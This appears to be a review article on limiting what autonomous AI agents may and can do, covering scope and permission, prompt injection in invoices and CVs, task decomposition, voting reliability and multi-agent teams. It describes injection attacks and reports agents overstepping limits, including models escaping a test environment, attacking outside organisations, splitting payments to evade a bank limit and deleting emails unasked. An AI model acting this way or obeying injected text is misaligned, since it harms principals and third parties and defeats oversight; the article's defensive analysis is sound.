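# Task decomposition and scope limits for autonomous AI agents in open, adversarial environments

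## Scope, permission and reach: what it means to bound an agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that reads a mailbox or sends a bank transfer. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Some agents do only one job, but companies increasingly sell general-purpose agents for everyday errands. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Muse and Gemini Spark as commercial examples and OpenClaw and Hermes as open-source ones.

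Bounding an agent means limiting what it is permitted to do, or what it is able to do, while leaving it free to work out how to do the job. Designers split a large goal into smaller tasks, state what each task authorises, put checks between the agent and its tools, and restrict the computing environment in which it runs. This is harder than for ordinary software because the agent chooses its own steps and strangers write much of what it reads.

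### How an agent works

The idea of an agent is older than language models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) goes back to Wooldridge and Jennings, who described an agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. It distinguishes agents by a closed loop in which the system acts, observes the result, and revises what it does next. Neither a single question to a chatbot nor a fixed script has such a loop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) credits ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning, actions and observations, with making the loop explicit for language models.

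An ordinary program called the harness runs the loop. At each step, it gives the model the task and a record of earlier tool calls and their results. The model replies with the next call or ends the run.

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small company asks an agent to go through the inbox, pay this month's supplier invoices of up to €1,000 each, and list the rest. The agent has four tools. It can read mail, read the company's supplier list (names and bank accounts), pay from the company's account, and send the bookkeeper a report. Its first call might return forty messages, including a €640 invoice from a printing firm. The agent finds the firm's account number on the supplier list and pays the invoice. The next message is an invoice for €2,300, which the agent lists in its report.

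Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. If the account number on the printer's invoice differs from the one on the supplier list, a script does whatever its programmer wrote for that case, or crashes. The agent improvises, which makes it both useful and risky. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that the loop is easy to draw but hard to validate, because the model has to choose the right subgoal, fill in the right arguments, notice when an observation is incomplete or hostile, and stop for the right reason.

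### Three sets of actions

Three sets of actions help describe a limit on an autonomous agent. To compare them, we identify each action by what it changes in the world.

| Set | What it contains | What fixes it | An example from the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, D | Actions the principal has delegated for this task | The instruction | Pay the printer's €640 invoice |
| Permission, P | Actions the software will not block | Access rights and tool settings | Pay a genuine invoice for €1,400 |
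| Reach, R | Everything the agent can in fact affect, including by routes nobody intended | The whole environment, people included | Get a supplier's bank details changed |

The distinction between D and P comes from *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), which defines a violation as an action that changes something and lies in P but outside D. The €1,400 payment is a violation because the bookkeeper asked only for a line in the report, even though the payment tool accepts the payment and the company owes the money. An action outside the scope is overreach, whether or not it does harm.

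Overreach is worth preventing even when it does no harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks her agent to suggest emails to delete. The agent deletes some itself, and they turn out to be promotions. She has lost nothing of value, but she has learned that the agent does things she did not ask for, and she may have to answer for its next decision. The same principle applies to human agents in the law of agency. Under the American Law Institute's definition, which Zhang and colleagues quote, an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and good results do not replace that control. The bookkeeper may also have set the €1,000 limit for a reason the agent cannot see, such as a low bank balance.

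Making P equal to D is impractical, Kanchi argues, because permissions follow roles and change slowly, while assignments follow tasks and change by the hour. No company reissues its access rights because today's job has a €1,000 limit. Tiffany and colleagues consider the same problem for individual tools. A transfer tool is appropriate for refunding somebody who sent money last week, but it enables theft if the request was to summarise an inbox. A rule fixed in advance has to allow the tool for both jobs or for neither.

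Kanchi's conclusion that permissions tailored to each task are not achievable at scale looks too strong. Tiffany and colleagues have a separate model write new rules for each request, which brings P much closer to D, though they concede that in general no set of rules admits only the appropriate courses of action. Some judgements depend on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

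Instructions to the model do not limit what the agent is able to do. A designer can tell the agent that it is a careful accounts clerk who never pays more than €1,000, and this may well influence what it proposes, but the payment tool will still accept €1,400. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls such instruction behavioural steering and denies that it sets an enforceable boundary by itself.

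D can be ambiguous because principals state it in ordinary language. An invoice for €960 before tax comes to €1,142.40 with 19% VAT, and the limit may not specify which amount counts. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a "delegation envelope" for such cases: the agent acts inside it, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. Where the system can only estimate whether an action qualifies, its estimate must meet a threshold that never falls as the stakes rise. An estimate good enough for filing a message may not be good enough for making a payment.

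D can extend beyond P, although Kanchi assumes that it lies within P. If the bank blocks any single transfer above €500 and the agent has an €800 invoice to pay, it ought to tell the bookkeeper. It may instead send two transfers of €400, defeating a control that someone at the company set up on purpose. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that got "not found" during a search, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) accordingly calls for privileges that are sufficient for the objective but not excessive. Tightening P is not automatically safe, because an agent that cannot do its job by the intended route is under pressure to find another.

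Kanchi's paper covers only D and P. The third set, R, accounts for what an agent can bring about without permission. In the invoice example, no tool edits the supplier list, so a change to a supplier's bank details lies outside P. But the agent writes a report that the bookkeeper reads. If the report says that the printing firm has moved to a new bank and gives an account number, the bookkeeper may well update the list. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about organisations: a system can influence the person who holds a decision right, or have technical access beyond its authorisation.

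The closest earlier concept to R is authority, as Miller and Shapiro described it in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). In their terms, permission covers what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority adds the effects it can cause through permitted dealings with other programs. If Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies, then Bob has authority to read the file but not permission. R is broader because it also includes software bugs, passwords left in a mailbox, and covert and side channels, which carry information through features built for another purpose. Miller and Shapiro set those channels aside and assume that the underlying system enforces its own rules.

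This makes R much harder to know than the other two. An administrator can look up P in the system's settings, but Bob's authority depends on how Alice and everything else on the path between Bob and the file behave. Miller and Shapiro show that one can still calculate a cautious outer limit from the arrangement of permissions alone, but the calculation yields only "no" or "maybe", and only for the channels in the model.

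### Open and adversarial environments

An environment is open if the designer cannot list its contents and participants in advance. The invoice agent's inbox is open because anyone with the address can put text into it, whereas the supplier list is closed because the company wrote every entry. Most of what the agent reads is untrusted data, meaning content that someone other than the principal may have written.

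In an open environment, an agent meets honest mistakes, such as a blurred scan or a supplier who types the wrong amount, and this noise does not depend on the defence. An adversary is a participant who chooses its behaviour to make the agent fail or serve the adversary's ends, and who looks for the case the defence handles worst. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) gave this contrast its best-known form. Ordinary engineering copes with what the paper calls Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by chance. The paper compares a network under hostile control to programming Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment.

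One of their cases is a British bank that wrote each customer's PIN, encrypted, on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it offline. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number, so a thief changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. Scratching or demagnetising a card would almost never pair one customer's account number with another's PIN. Such flaws can also stay hidden for a long time. An attack on a protocol that Needham had co-designed in 1978 took seventeen years to come to light, although the protocol consists of a handful of messages.

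Under noise, a defence fails at its average rate over the inputs that arrive, but against an adversary, what matters is how it handles the worst input the adversary can find. Suppose a check wrongly passes one forged invoice in 10,000. Someone who sends 10,000 varied forgeries has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9999^10,000). They can then reuse whatever worked, so the one-in-10,000 rate no longer predicts how often the check will fail. Tests that replay a fixed list of old attacks therefore overstate safety, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asks for evaluations that adapt to the system under test.

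Adversaries differ in what they control. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by access into seven kinds, from a user who can only send prompts to an insider with free access to the logs and settings. For a running agent, four kinds of control matter most: control over the data it reads, the request it receives, the other party to a transaction, and the list of actions it sees.

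An adversary who controls the data an agent reads can lie to it, for instance by forging an invoice. The adversary can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in the data that the agent treats as an instruction. A line of white text on a white page might tell the agent to pay all open invoices to a new account. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides in a CV an instruction to approve it for interview. A database can keep commands and data apart, so that it never runs a customer's name as a command, but a language model receives its instructions and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next.

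Security writers call this form "indirect" when the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text in something the system will later read, and CAISI uses "agent hijacking" when the victim is an agent. Jailbreaking differs in that it is usually an attempt to make a model break its safety rules, though Natanzi and Tang note that the two can overlap. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, as if they had handed the attacker the tools directly. In the notation above, a successful injection gives the attacker all of P, and the €1,000 limit in D offers no protection if the payment tool would also allow €50,000.

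Control of the request is worse in one respect, because the adversary then writes D. If someone takes over the bookkeeper's session and types in a fraudulent task, an agent that stays strictly within scope carries out the fraud. Tiffany and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the request is genuine, and their system does not check whether it is benign.

The other party to a transaction may be who it claims to be and still cheat. For example, a real supplier can bill twice for one delivery under two invoice numbers. A prompt injection filter would not catch this, because the invoices contain no hidden instructions.

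The list of actions shown to the agent is the least obvious thing to attack. Kanchi describes an insider who controls this menu but not the task, the rewards or the permissions. An entry such as "pay overdue invoice, €1,400, avoids late fee" gives the agent no new permission, since the payment tool already accepted that sum. Yet in Kanchi's main experiment, no agent interfered with a colleague's work unless the menu listed that action. The logs then record the overreach as the agent's own action. Often no insider is involved, because many frameworks list every available action by default.

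### Four ways a bound can fail

The principal may state the scope wrongly. For example, the bookkeeper might forget to mention that the company is disputing a caterer's €700 bill, and the agent would then pay it as instructed. A check that compares the agent's actions with its instructions would not stop the payment.

The agent may act outside a scope that the principal stated correctly, by paying the €1,400 invoice. A prompt injection or a supplier's honest warning about late fees can cause this. A perfect check of every action against D would prevent this failure, and most enforcement methods are designed to address it.

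The environment may be wider than the designers or the agent believe. For example, the company may think it has connected the agent to a test account at the bank when the account is live. Kanchi recalls two disclosures from July 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, falsely believing that "all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope". OpenAI reported that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases, R extended well beyond the test people thought they were running.

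Finally, allowed actions may add up to a forbidden result. A builder finishes a €2,700 job and sends three invoices of €900. Each payment lies within D and P, but the company pays €2,700 for one job without anyone looking at it. A stricter check on each payment would not help, because no single payment breaks the rule. Kanchi cites a proof by Pandey and colleagues that, in general, authorising every action correctly does not guarantee that the whole is authorised.

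## Splitting a goal into subtasks

Decomposition means dividing a task into subtasks, each with its own input, output and test of completion. "Deal with this month's invoices" has no obvious test, but anyone can check "Read the total from this invoice" by comparing the answer with the page. A small job is usually easier to do and to check than a large one. It is also easier to confine, since the component that reads the total doesn't need access to the payment tool.

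Computer scientists divided tasks this way long before language models. In a hierarchical task network, people write a library of recipes in advance. Each recipe replaces a large task with smaller ones and fixes their order, so "pay an invoice" might become "look up the account", "transfer the amount" and "file the receipt". The planning program keeps replacing tasks until only actions the machine can carry out directly are left. Earl Sacerdoti described an early planner of this kind in *A Structure for Plans and Behavior* (1975), and Erol, Hendler and Nau analysed the formal theory in *HTN Planning: Complexity and Expressivity* (1994). The library limits the planner to plans that the recipes can generate, but somebody has to write recipes for every kind of task that may come up.

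In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, a task can be split into "options". Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option by the set of states in which it may start, a policy that picks actions while it runs, and a stopping condition that gives the probability of ending in each state. For a robot, "go to the door" could be an option that can start anywhere in the room, has a policy that steers towards the door, and stops there. A higher-level policy chooses among options as though each were a single action. The stopping condition determines only when control returns to the higher level, so an option can stop without having achieved anything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that such hierarchies lack explicit mechanisms for handling a lower-level policy that fails.

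A language model can write a plausible list of subtasks for a request that nobody foresaw, without a recipe library or practice at the particular job. But the designer can no longer be sure that every plan comes from an approved set.

### Planners and executors

Many agents divide the work between a planner and executors. The planner is a call to a language model that turns the goal into a list of subtasks. Each executor is a further call, often to the same model with a different prompt, that carries out one of them. A planner that also hands out the work and combines the results is an orchestrator, and its executors are workers. For the invoice job, the plan might look like this:

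| Subtask | Input | Output | Test of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the invoices | This month's messages | A label for each message | Every message has a label |
| Read an invoice | One invoice | Supplier, invoice number, amount | The line items add up to the amount |
| Match the supplier | Supplier's name, supplier list | Account number | Name and number stand together on the list |
| Sort | Amount | "Pay" or "list" | The label agrees with the €1,000 limit |
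| Pay | Amount, account number | Bank confirmation | Confirmation shows the same amount and account |
| Report | All the records | A list for the bookkeeper | Every invoice appears once, as paid or as listed |

The harness then works through the plan. Executors can read different invoices at the same time, because reading one does not depend on reading another. Each executor receives a single invoice and has no access to the bank. Sorting needs no language model, since a line of code can compare €640 with €1,000. Each payment starts only after its supplier match is complete, and the report is written after all the other subtasks finish.

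These tests vary in strength. The bank's confirmation shows whether €640 went to the printer's account. The test on the first subtask is much weaker, because it establishes that every message has a label but not that the labels are correct. If the executor mistakes an invoice for advertising, that invoice is left out of the rest of the run. The final test will not find it either, because the report covers every invoice the agent identified.

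When a subtask fails its test, the right response depends on whether the agent can undo it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes letting a system reassign a reversible subtask automatically, but having it stop or call a person when the failed subtask is irreversible and important. Rereading an invoice does almost no harm, but an agent that retries a payment because the bank's confirmation never arrived may pay twice.

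A planner can write the whole list of subtasks before anything runs, or revise it after each result. People can inspect a fixed plan beforehand, and it offers some protection against injected instructions, because an email that arrives later cannot add a step. But a fixed plan works poorly when something unexpected happens, such as an invoice arriving in Swiss francs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests a compromise: the planner drafts several ways of splitting the job, estimates the cost and chance of success of each, and keeps the rejected drafts in case circumstances change.

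Part of an instruction can also be lost each time one agent hands a task to another. Suppose the planner tells an executor to pay the attached invoices but leaves out the €1,000 limit. The executor cannot know that the €1,400 invoice is outside the scope. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows a term from the study of organisations, the zone of indifference, for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. In a long chain of delegation, a small misunderstanding can reach the last agent uncorrected because it falls within every agent's zone of indifference. The paper proposes that agents question requests that are technically permissible but ambiguous in context, and that each specification state roles and resource limits as well as inputs and outputs. Even then, an executor that sees one invoice at a time cannot notice that a builder has split one bill into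 three to stay under the limit.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps fail independently, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Then a task with s steps succeeds with probability p^s. At 99% per step, a task with 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and one with 1,000 steps succeeds about 0.004% of the time. The odds are often better in real work because an agent may notice a mistake and fix it, but many mistakes in a payment run are hard to reverse.

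Splitting the task does not by itself change this product, because a thousand one-step calls still have a thousand chances to fail. Splitting helps because each call has less text to keep track of, which tends to raise p, and because each boundary between subtasks is a place to catch an error before it does damage. If a check catches nine in ten wrong outputs and never rejects a right one, and each rejection triggers a new attempt, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of a thousand flawless steps rises from 0.004% to about 36%.

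Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took task splitting to an extreme. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Reasoning models that other researchers tested in 2025 did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

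The system, MAKER, gives every move to a separate model call. Each call receives the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, so the next move is never ambiguous. The call returns a move and the resulting position, and MAKER passes both to the next call. MAKER samples several answers for each move and accepts one when it leads every other answer by k votes. It discards answers that run past 750 tokens (fragments of words) or break the required format, on the theory that both are signs of faulty reasoning.

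If there are only two candidate answers, and each vote independently goes to the right one with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and vice versa, turns any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead into one that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The swapped sequence is exactly ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original. Every winning sequence has a swapped version, so this ratio is also the odds of the wrong answer winning. Requiring a lead of k therefore raises the odds on a single vote to the k-th power. If a single vote is right 99% of the time (p = 0.99), its odds are 99 to 1, and k = 4 raises them to about 96 million to 1. Over a million steps, that gives about a 99% chance of no error at all, compared with about 36% for k = 3.

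In the experiment, the researchers used a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, whose error rate on this task was on the order of one in a thousand. If the rate were exactly one in a thousand, a lead of two would complete the puzzle about 35% of the time and a lead of three about 99.9% of the time. The researchers chose three, and MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

A step takes roughly k/(2p − 1) votes on average, and the k needed for a given overall reliability grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Even so, three votes per move come to more than three million model calls. Meyerson and colleagues first ran small trials to find which model would be cheapest, given the number of votes each would need. They chose neither the model with the lowest price per token (gpt-4.1-nano) nor the most accurate one (o3-mini), and they estimate that their choice saved thousands of dollars.

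Larger subtasks would have been far more expensive, because votes count together only if they match exactly. Two samples of a single move usually match, but at 99% accuracy per move, two samples of a thousand-move sequence almost never do. By the paper's cost formula, giving each call a thousand moves would multiply the expected cost by about 23,000, ignoring a small change in k.

The researchers supplied the strategy in every prompt, and MAKER had to carry it out. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the achievement in its announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), as the flawless execution of a known plan. The announcement also claims that no single-agent model can match the result. That is fair only if the single agent has no tools, because an agent that can write and run code could solve the puzzle with a short program. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and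 defend the puzzle as a test of how long a model can keep executing steps.

A preliminary experiment on multiplication also let the models do the splitting. In some calls, they proposed ways to break a problem into two smaller ones and a rule for combining the answers. In others, they voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication has a single right answer, though. An invoice run includes steps such as deciding whether a message is an invoice or a quotation, where two executors can word the same conclusion differently. Votes on these steps can't be counted without first judging whether the answers agree, and that judgment can also be wrong.

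### When the errors agree

The voting formula assumes that the votes are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Even if p averages 99%, a single step at which most samples are wrong can ruin the whole run.

Meyerson and colleagues found mild violations of the assumption that errors are independent and equally likely on every move, even without an adversary. Under that assumption, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves in the whole puzzle, but this happened on considerably more. The main benefit they found in discarding long and badly formatted answers was that it reduced this number.

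Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the published samples, the model sometimes read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top one, and proposed the same illegal move each time. But it wrote the resulting position in two different ways, and because MAKER compares whole answers, the votes for the illegal move were split between two candidates. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples. If the wrong answers had been identical, the vote would have been closer.

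Correlation between agents also limits how much extra agents can add. A standard statistical formula gives the number of independent voters equivalent to N correlated ones as N/(1 + (N − 1)r), where r is the correlation between any two. With r = 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits a scaling law to this kind of loss. The law estimates from a small pilot how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. One of its two parameters indicates whether further agents keep adding evidence or the team has reached a hard limit.

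An adversary can do much more damage to voting than chance errors in a puzzle can, because every voter reads the same input. Suppose an agent asks several executors which account to pay, and each reads the printer's invoice and the email that came with it, a plausible forgery saying that the printer has changed banks. If the email convinces 70% of the samples, a single sample gives the right account 30% of the time (p = 0.3). Voting with k = 4 gives it about 3% of the time, and k = 10 about 0.02%. Meyerson and colleagues state their formula for p above one half. The same algebra holds below one half, but there voting favors the wrong answer, and raising k makes that answer more likely to win.

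Testing beforehand would probably not reveal the problem. Meyerson and colleagues estimated p from 10,000 randomly chosen moves. One poisoned step in a million barely changes the average, and a sample of that size has only about a 1% chance of containing it. For future work, they suggest rewording the prompt between samples or using different models for different roles. Rewording should help when the phrasing has confused the model, as may have happened at move 10,241. It will do little against a forged letter, because the letter's false claims stay the same however the prompt is worded. Using different models may help more, but only if the forgery fails to convince most of them.

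A better defence is to consult evidence that the adversary cannot edit, such as the supplier list. One lookup there is more useful than any number of opinions about the email. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes MAKER's voting, which it describes as random redundancy, from the sound local checks that its own theory covers. It also excludes debate between models from that theory, because their messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. The type of check also matters, because a rule that line items must add up to the total catches a misread digit but not a competent forgery, in which the sums will be correct.

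### Splitting until each part can be checked

If most of the benefit of splitting a goal comes from checking the pieces, it makes sense to choose pieces that can be checked. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind researchers, calls this "contract-first decomposition". Under this rule, an agent may hand out a subtask only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the subtask until every piece fits an available check, such as an automated software test or a formal proof.

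Splitting a goal can make it easier to verify. For example, "Handle the printer's invoice" is hard to verify as a whole because it covers reading, matching, judging and paying. After two rounds of splitting, ordinary code can test most of the pieces.

The proposal lists four ways to verify a result. The delegator can inspect it directly or hire a trusted auditor. The executor can supply a cryptographic proof that a given program ran correctly on a given input, or several agents can judge the result, with a reward for those who side with the majority. The last method is voting again, so a forgery that convinces most of the judges defeats it, and the reward gives the others a reason to go along. A cryptographic proof rules out a tampered computation but doesn't show whether the input was genuine. The proposal also warns that a malicious executor can hide instructions in its work aimed at the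 AI model checking it.

Some tasks can be split only in part. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to write a letter that rejects the caterer's disputed €700 bill without losing the caterer. The agent can establish what the company ordered, what arrived, when it arrived, and what the bill says, and can check each fact against a document. Judging whether the letter is firm enough and friendly enough cannot be split into subtasks with precise tests. Dividing the letter into an opening, an argument and a closing does not help, because whether the opening is too cold depends on how much the company concedes in the argument. Judging single sentences works even less well, because every sentence may be accurate and polite while the letter as a whole gives up the company's case.

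*Intelligent AI Delegation* allows for such work. It grades tasks by how subjective their success criteria are, and says that subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, typically need a person to supply the values and repeated rounds of feedback. It also acknowledges that judges can disagree even with a precise rubric, and that some errors come to light long after a task has been marked complete. For disputes, it proposes a financial deposit from the executor and an arbitration panel, but these would do little for a company that has already lost its caterer. The bookkeeper therefore reads the letter before it goes out, though the rule saves her from rechecking the dates and amounts.

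Contract-first decomposition can also make the opposite mistake and approve a split that does no good. A job may divide into pieces that are all easy to verify and still go better in one piece. *Intelligent AI Delegation* allows for this by exempting short, certain and unimportant tasks, for which the overhead of delegation would exceed the value of the work. How often splitting does more harm than good is an empirical question.

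### One agent or several

A single agent can work through a list of subtasks, so dividing them among several agents is a separate decision. The best evidence on that decision comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of test tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations in all. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, members of a decentralised team debate as equals, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets workers communicate directly to some extent. The study kept prompts and tools the same and matched the total number of working rounds, so each team member had fewer rounds than an agent working alone.

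The average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%), but the effect varied enormously. The percentages below are relative to the single agent's score.

| Test | Kind of work | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Searching many websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
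| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The records of individual runs show why the two extremes occurred. In the financial tasks, one worker can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. None needs the others' results, and the orchestrator combines the findings at the end. A single agent must do all this in sequence and tends to search less widely.

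In PlanCraft, by contrast, a single agent makes a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the item. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe lookup is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory, so two of the three had nothing useful to do, and the team used up its budget on messages. The outputs of both needless subtasks are easy to verify. Whether each step depends on the one before explains the contrast between the two sets of tasks, and difficulty alone cannot, since they score almost the same on the researchers' measure of complexity (0.41 and 0.42).

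In the invoice job, the forty messages can be read in parallel, but matching, sorting and paying any one invoice are sequential steps. An orchestrator could sensibly divide the reading among several agents and leave each invoice's sequence to a single executor or to plain code.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The trend is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but the threshold is rough. It comes from dividing one regression coefficient by another, and the first is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Single agents score well below 45% on Terminal-Bench, yet centralised teams did 19% worse there than single agents. The regression picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is better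 at ranking designs than at forecasting scores. The newest models in the study date from 2025. Stronger models pass the threshold on more tasks, which suggests that teams are now useful for fewer tasks, at least where a single agent can keep track of all the work.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that using a team tends to improve performance on work that divides into parallel parts but can reduce it on sequential or tightly coupled work, where communication overhead is high and coordination fails. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents, all running on the same model. In teams that worked well at all, performance rose with the first additional agents, peaked, and then declined as redundant and conflicting lines of reasoning accumulated. Token use grew roughly with the square of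 the number of agents.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams of agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how often teams fail. Teams failed their tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Average success was 46.6% for a single agent and 37.0% for independent teams. Error amplification did not significantly predict performance once the researchers had accounted for efficiency and other factors.

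A simple mechanism could explain the ordering. Agents in an independent team never communicate, so they cannot pass mistakes to each other, but nothing catches those mistakes either. An orchestrator that checks each result before using it can catch some of them.

The same thing can happen inside a single run of the invoice job. Suppose an executor misreads €1,960 as €960 and nobody checks the line items. The sorting step correctly labels €960 as payable, the payment step transfers that amount, the bank's confirmation matches the record, and the report lists the invoice as paid. Every later test passes because it compares the work with the record instead of the invoice. The agent has paid part of a bill that it should only have listed, and the only test that could have prevented this belongs at the step where the amount is first recorded.

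## Stating what a task authorises

A bookkeeper tells an agent, "Pay this month's supplier invoices of up to €1,000 each, and list the rest." The agent can't tell from this instruction whether to pay three of the bills in the inbox. An electrician who isn't on the supplier list has sent a bill for €300, and paying it to the account printed on the invoice would mean adding a new payee, which the bookkeeper never mentioned. A cleaning firm's invoice is dated last month but arrived on the 2nd of this month. The printer has sent a reminder for a bill that nobody paid in the spring.

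### Why an instruction cannot cover everything

The same difficulty arises in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which fixes what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long held that people can rarely, if ever, write one. The paper's example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the buyer didn't mean to pay for rotten peas, and the seller didn't mean to deliver after a hurricane had destroyed the crop.

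Most of the reasons apply to the bookkeeper. She can't foresee every situation, such as a supplier starting to overcharge after she has given the instruction. The meaning of her words depends on context: "this month's" could refer to the date on the invoice, the day it arrived or the day it falls due. With forty messages, she could probably pay the invoices herself in less time than it would take to think of the cases and write full rules. Even a written condition such as "Pay only for goods that have arrived" is no use if the agent can't find out what is in the warehouse.

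People also leave contracts incomplete on purpose, so they can settle a point when they know more. "List the rest" is a clause of this kind. With it, the bookkeeper doesn't have to decide in advance what to do about a €2,300 invoice.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing about reward functions, the scores that a learning system tries to maximise, but their reasons also apply to permissions. A flaw in a reward function pushes the system towards the wrong behaviour. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a program with points in a boat-racing game, the program learned to circle through the targets without finishing the race. A gap in a scope creates no such pressure, and its effect depends on how the software handles actions that nobody listed.

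John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) describes a similar problem in logic. To cross a river in a rowboat, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and a reader can always think of another condition. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. His solution was to have a program assume that the boat will work unless the facts it has imply an obstacle. That default suits planning, because a planner that required proof of every condition would never act. For permissions, a designer may want the opposite default, in which an agent assumes that an action is not authorised unless the facts it has imply that it is.

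### Refusing whatever is unlisted

Software that refuses by default allows only the listed actions. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this in 1975, and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes their statement that "the default situation is lack of access".

With the default, every possible action is either allowed or forbidden, including actions that nobody thought of. If the agent may only pay accounts on the supplier list, the electrician, who isn't on it, has to wait. But the result can still be wrong. A rule that allows payments of up to €1,000 to listed suppliers also allows the agent to pay the caterer's disputed €700 bill. And if the list of allowed actions omits a necessary one, the agent can't finish the work.

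In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) gave an agent 20 office tasks involving files and email, such as backing up important documents. With no policy, it completed 14 on average. Under a fixed policy that blocked every change to files or mail, it completed none, because every task required writing something. A looser policy that blocked only deletions raised the average to 12.2. How much work a restriction blocks also depends on the agent. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model.

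A task may have no single smallest list of permissions, even when everything about the task is known. Suppose an agent can get invoices either from a mailbox or from a shared folder that also holds contracts. Each permission is enough for the job, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish and found such ties in 3.2% of Google tasks and about 30% to 33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, calendars and files. Ranking the options by risk often fails to break the tie. For example, Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 operations and one that reaches 11. Somebody therefore has to choose which data to expose, because the task description doesn't specify it.

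### Hand-written policies

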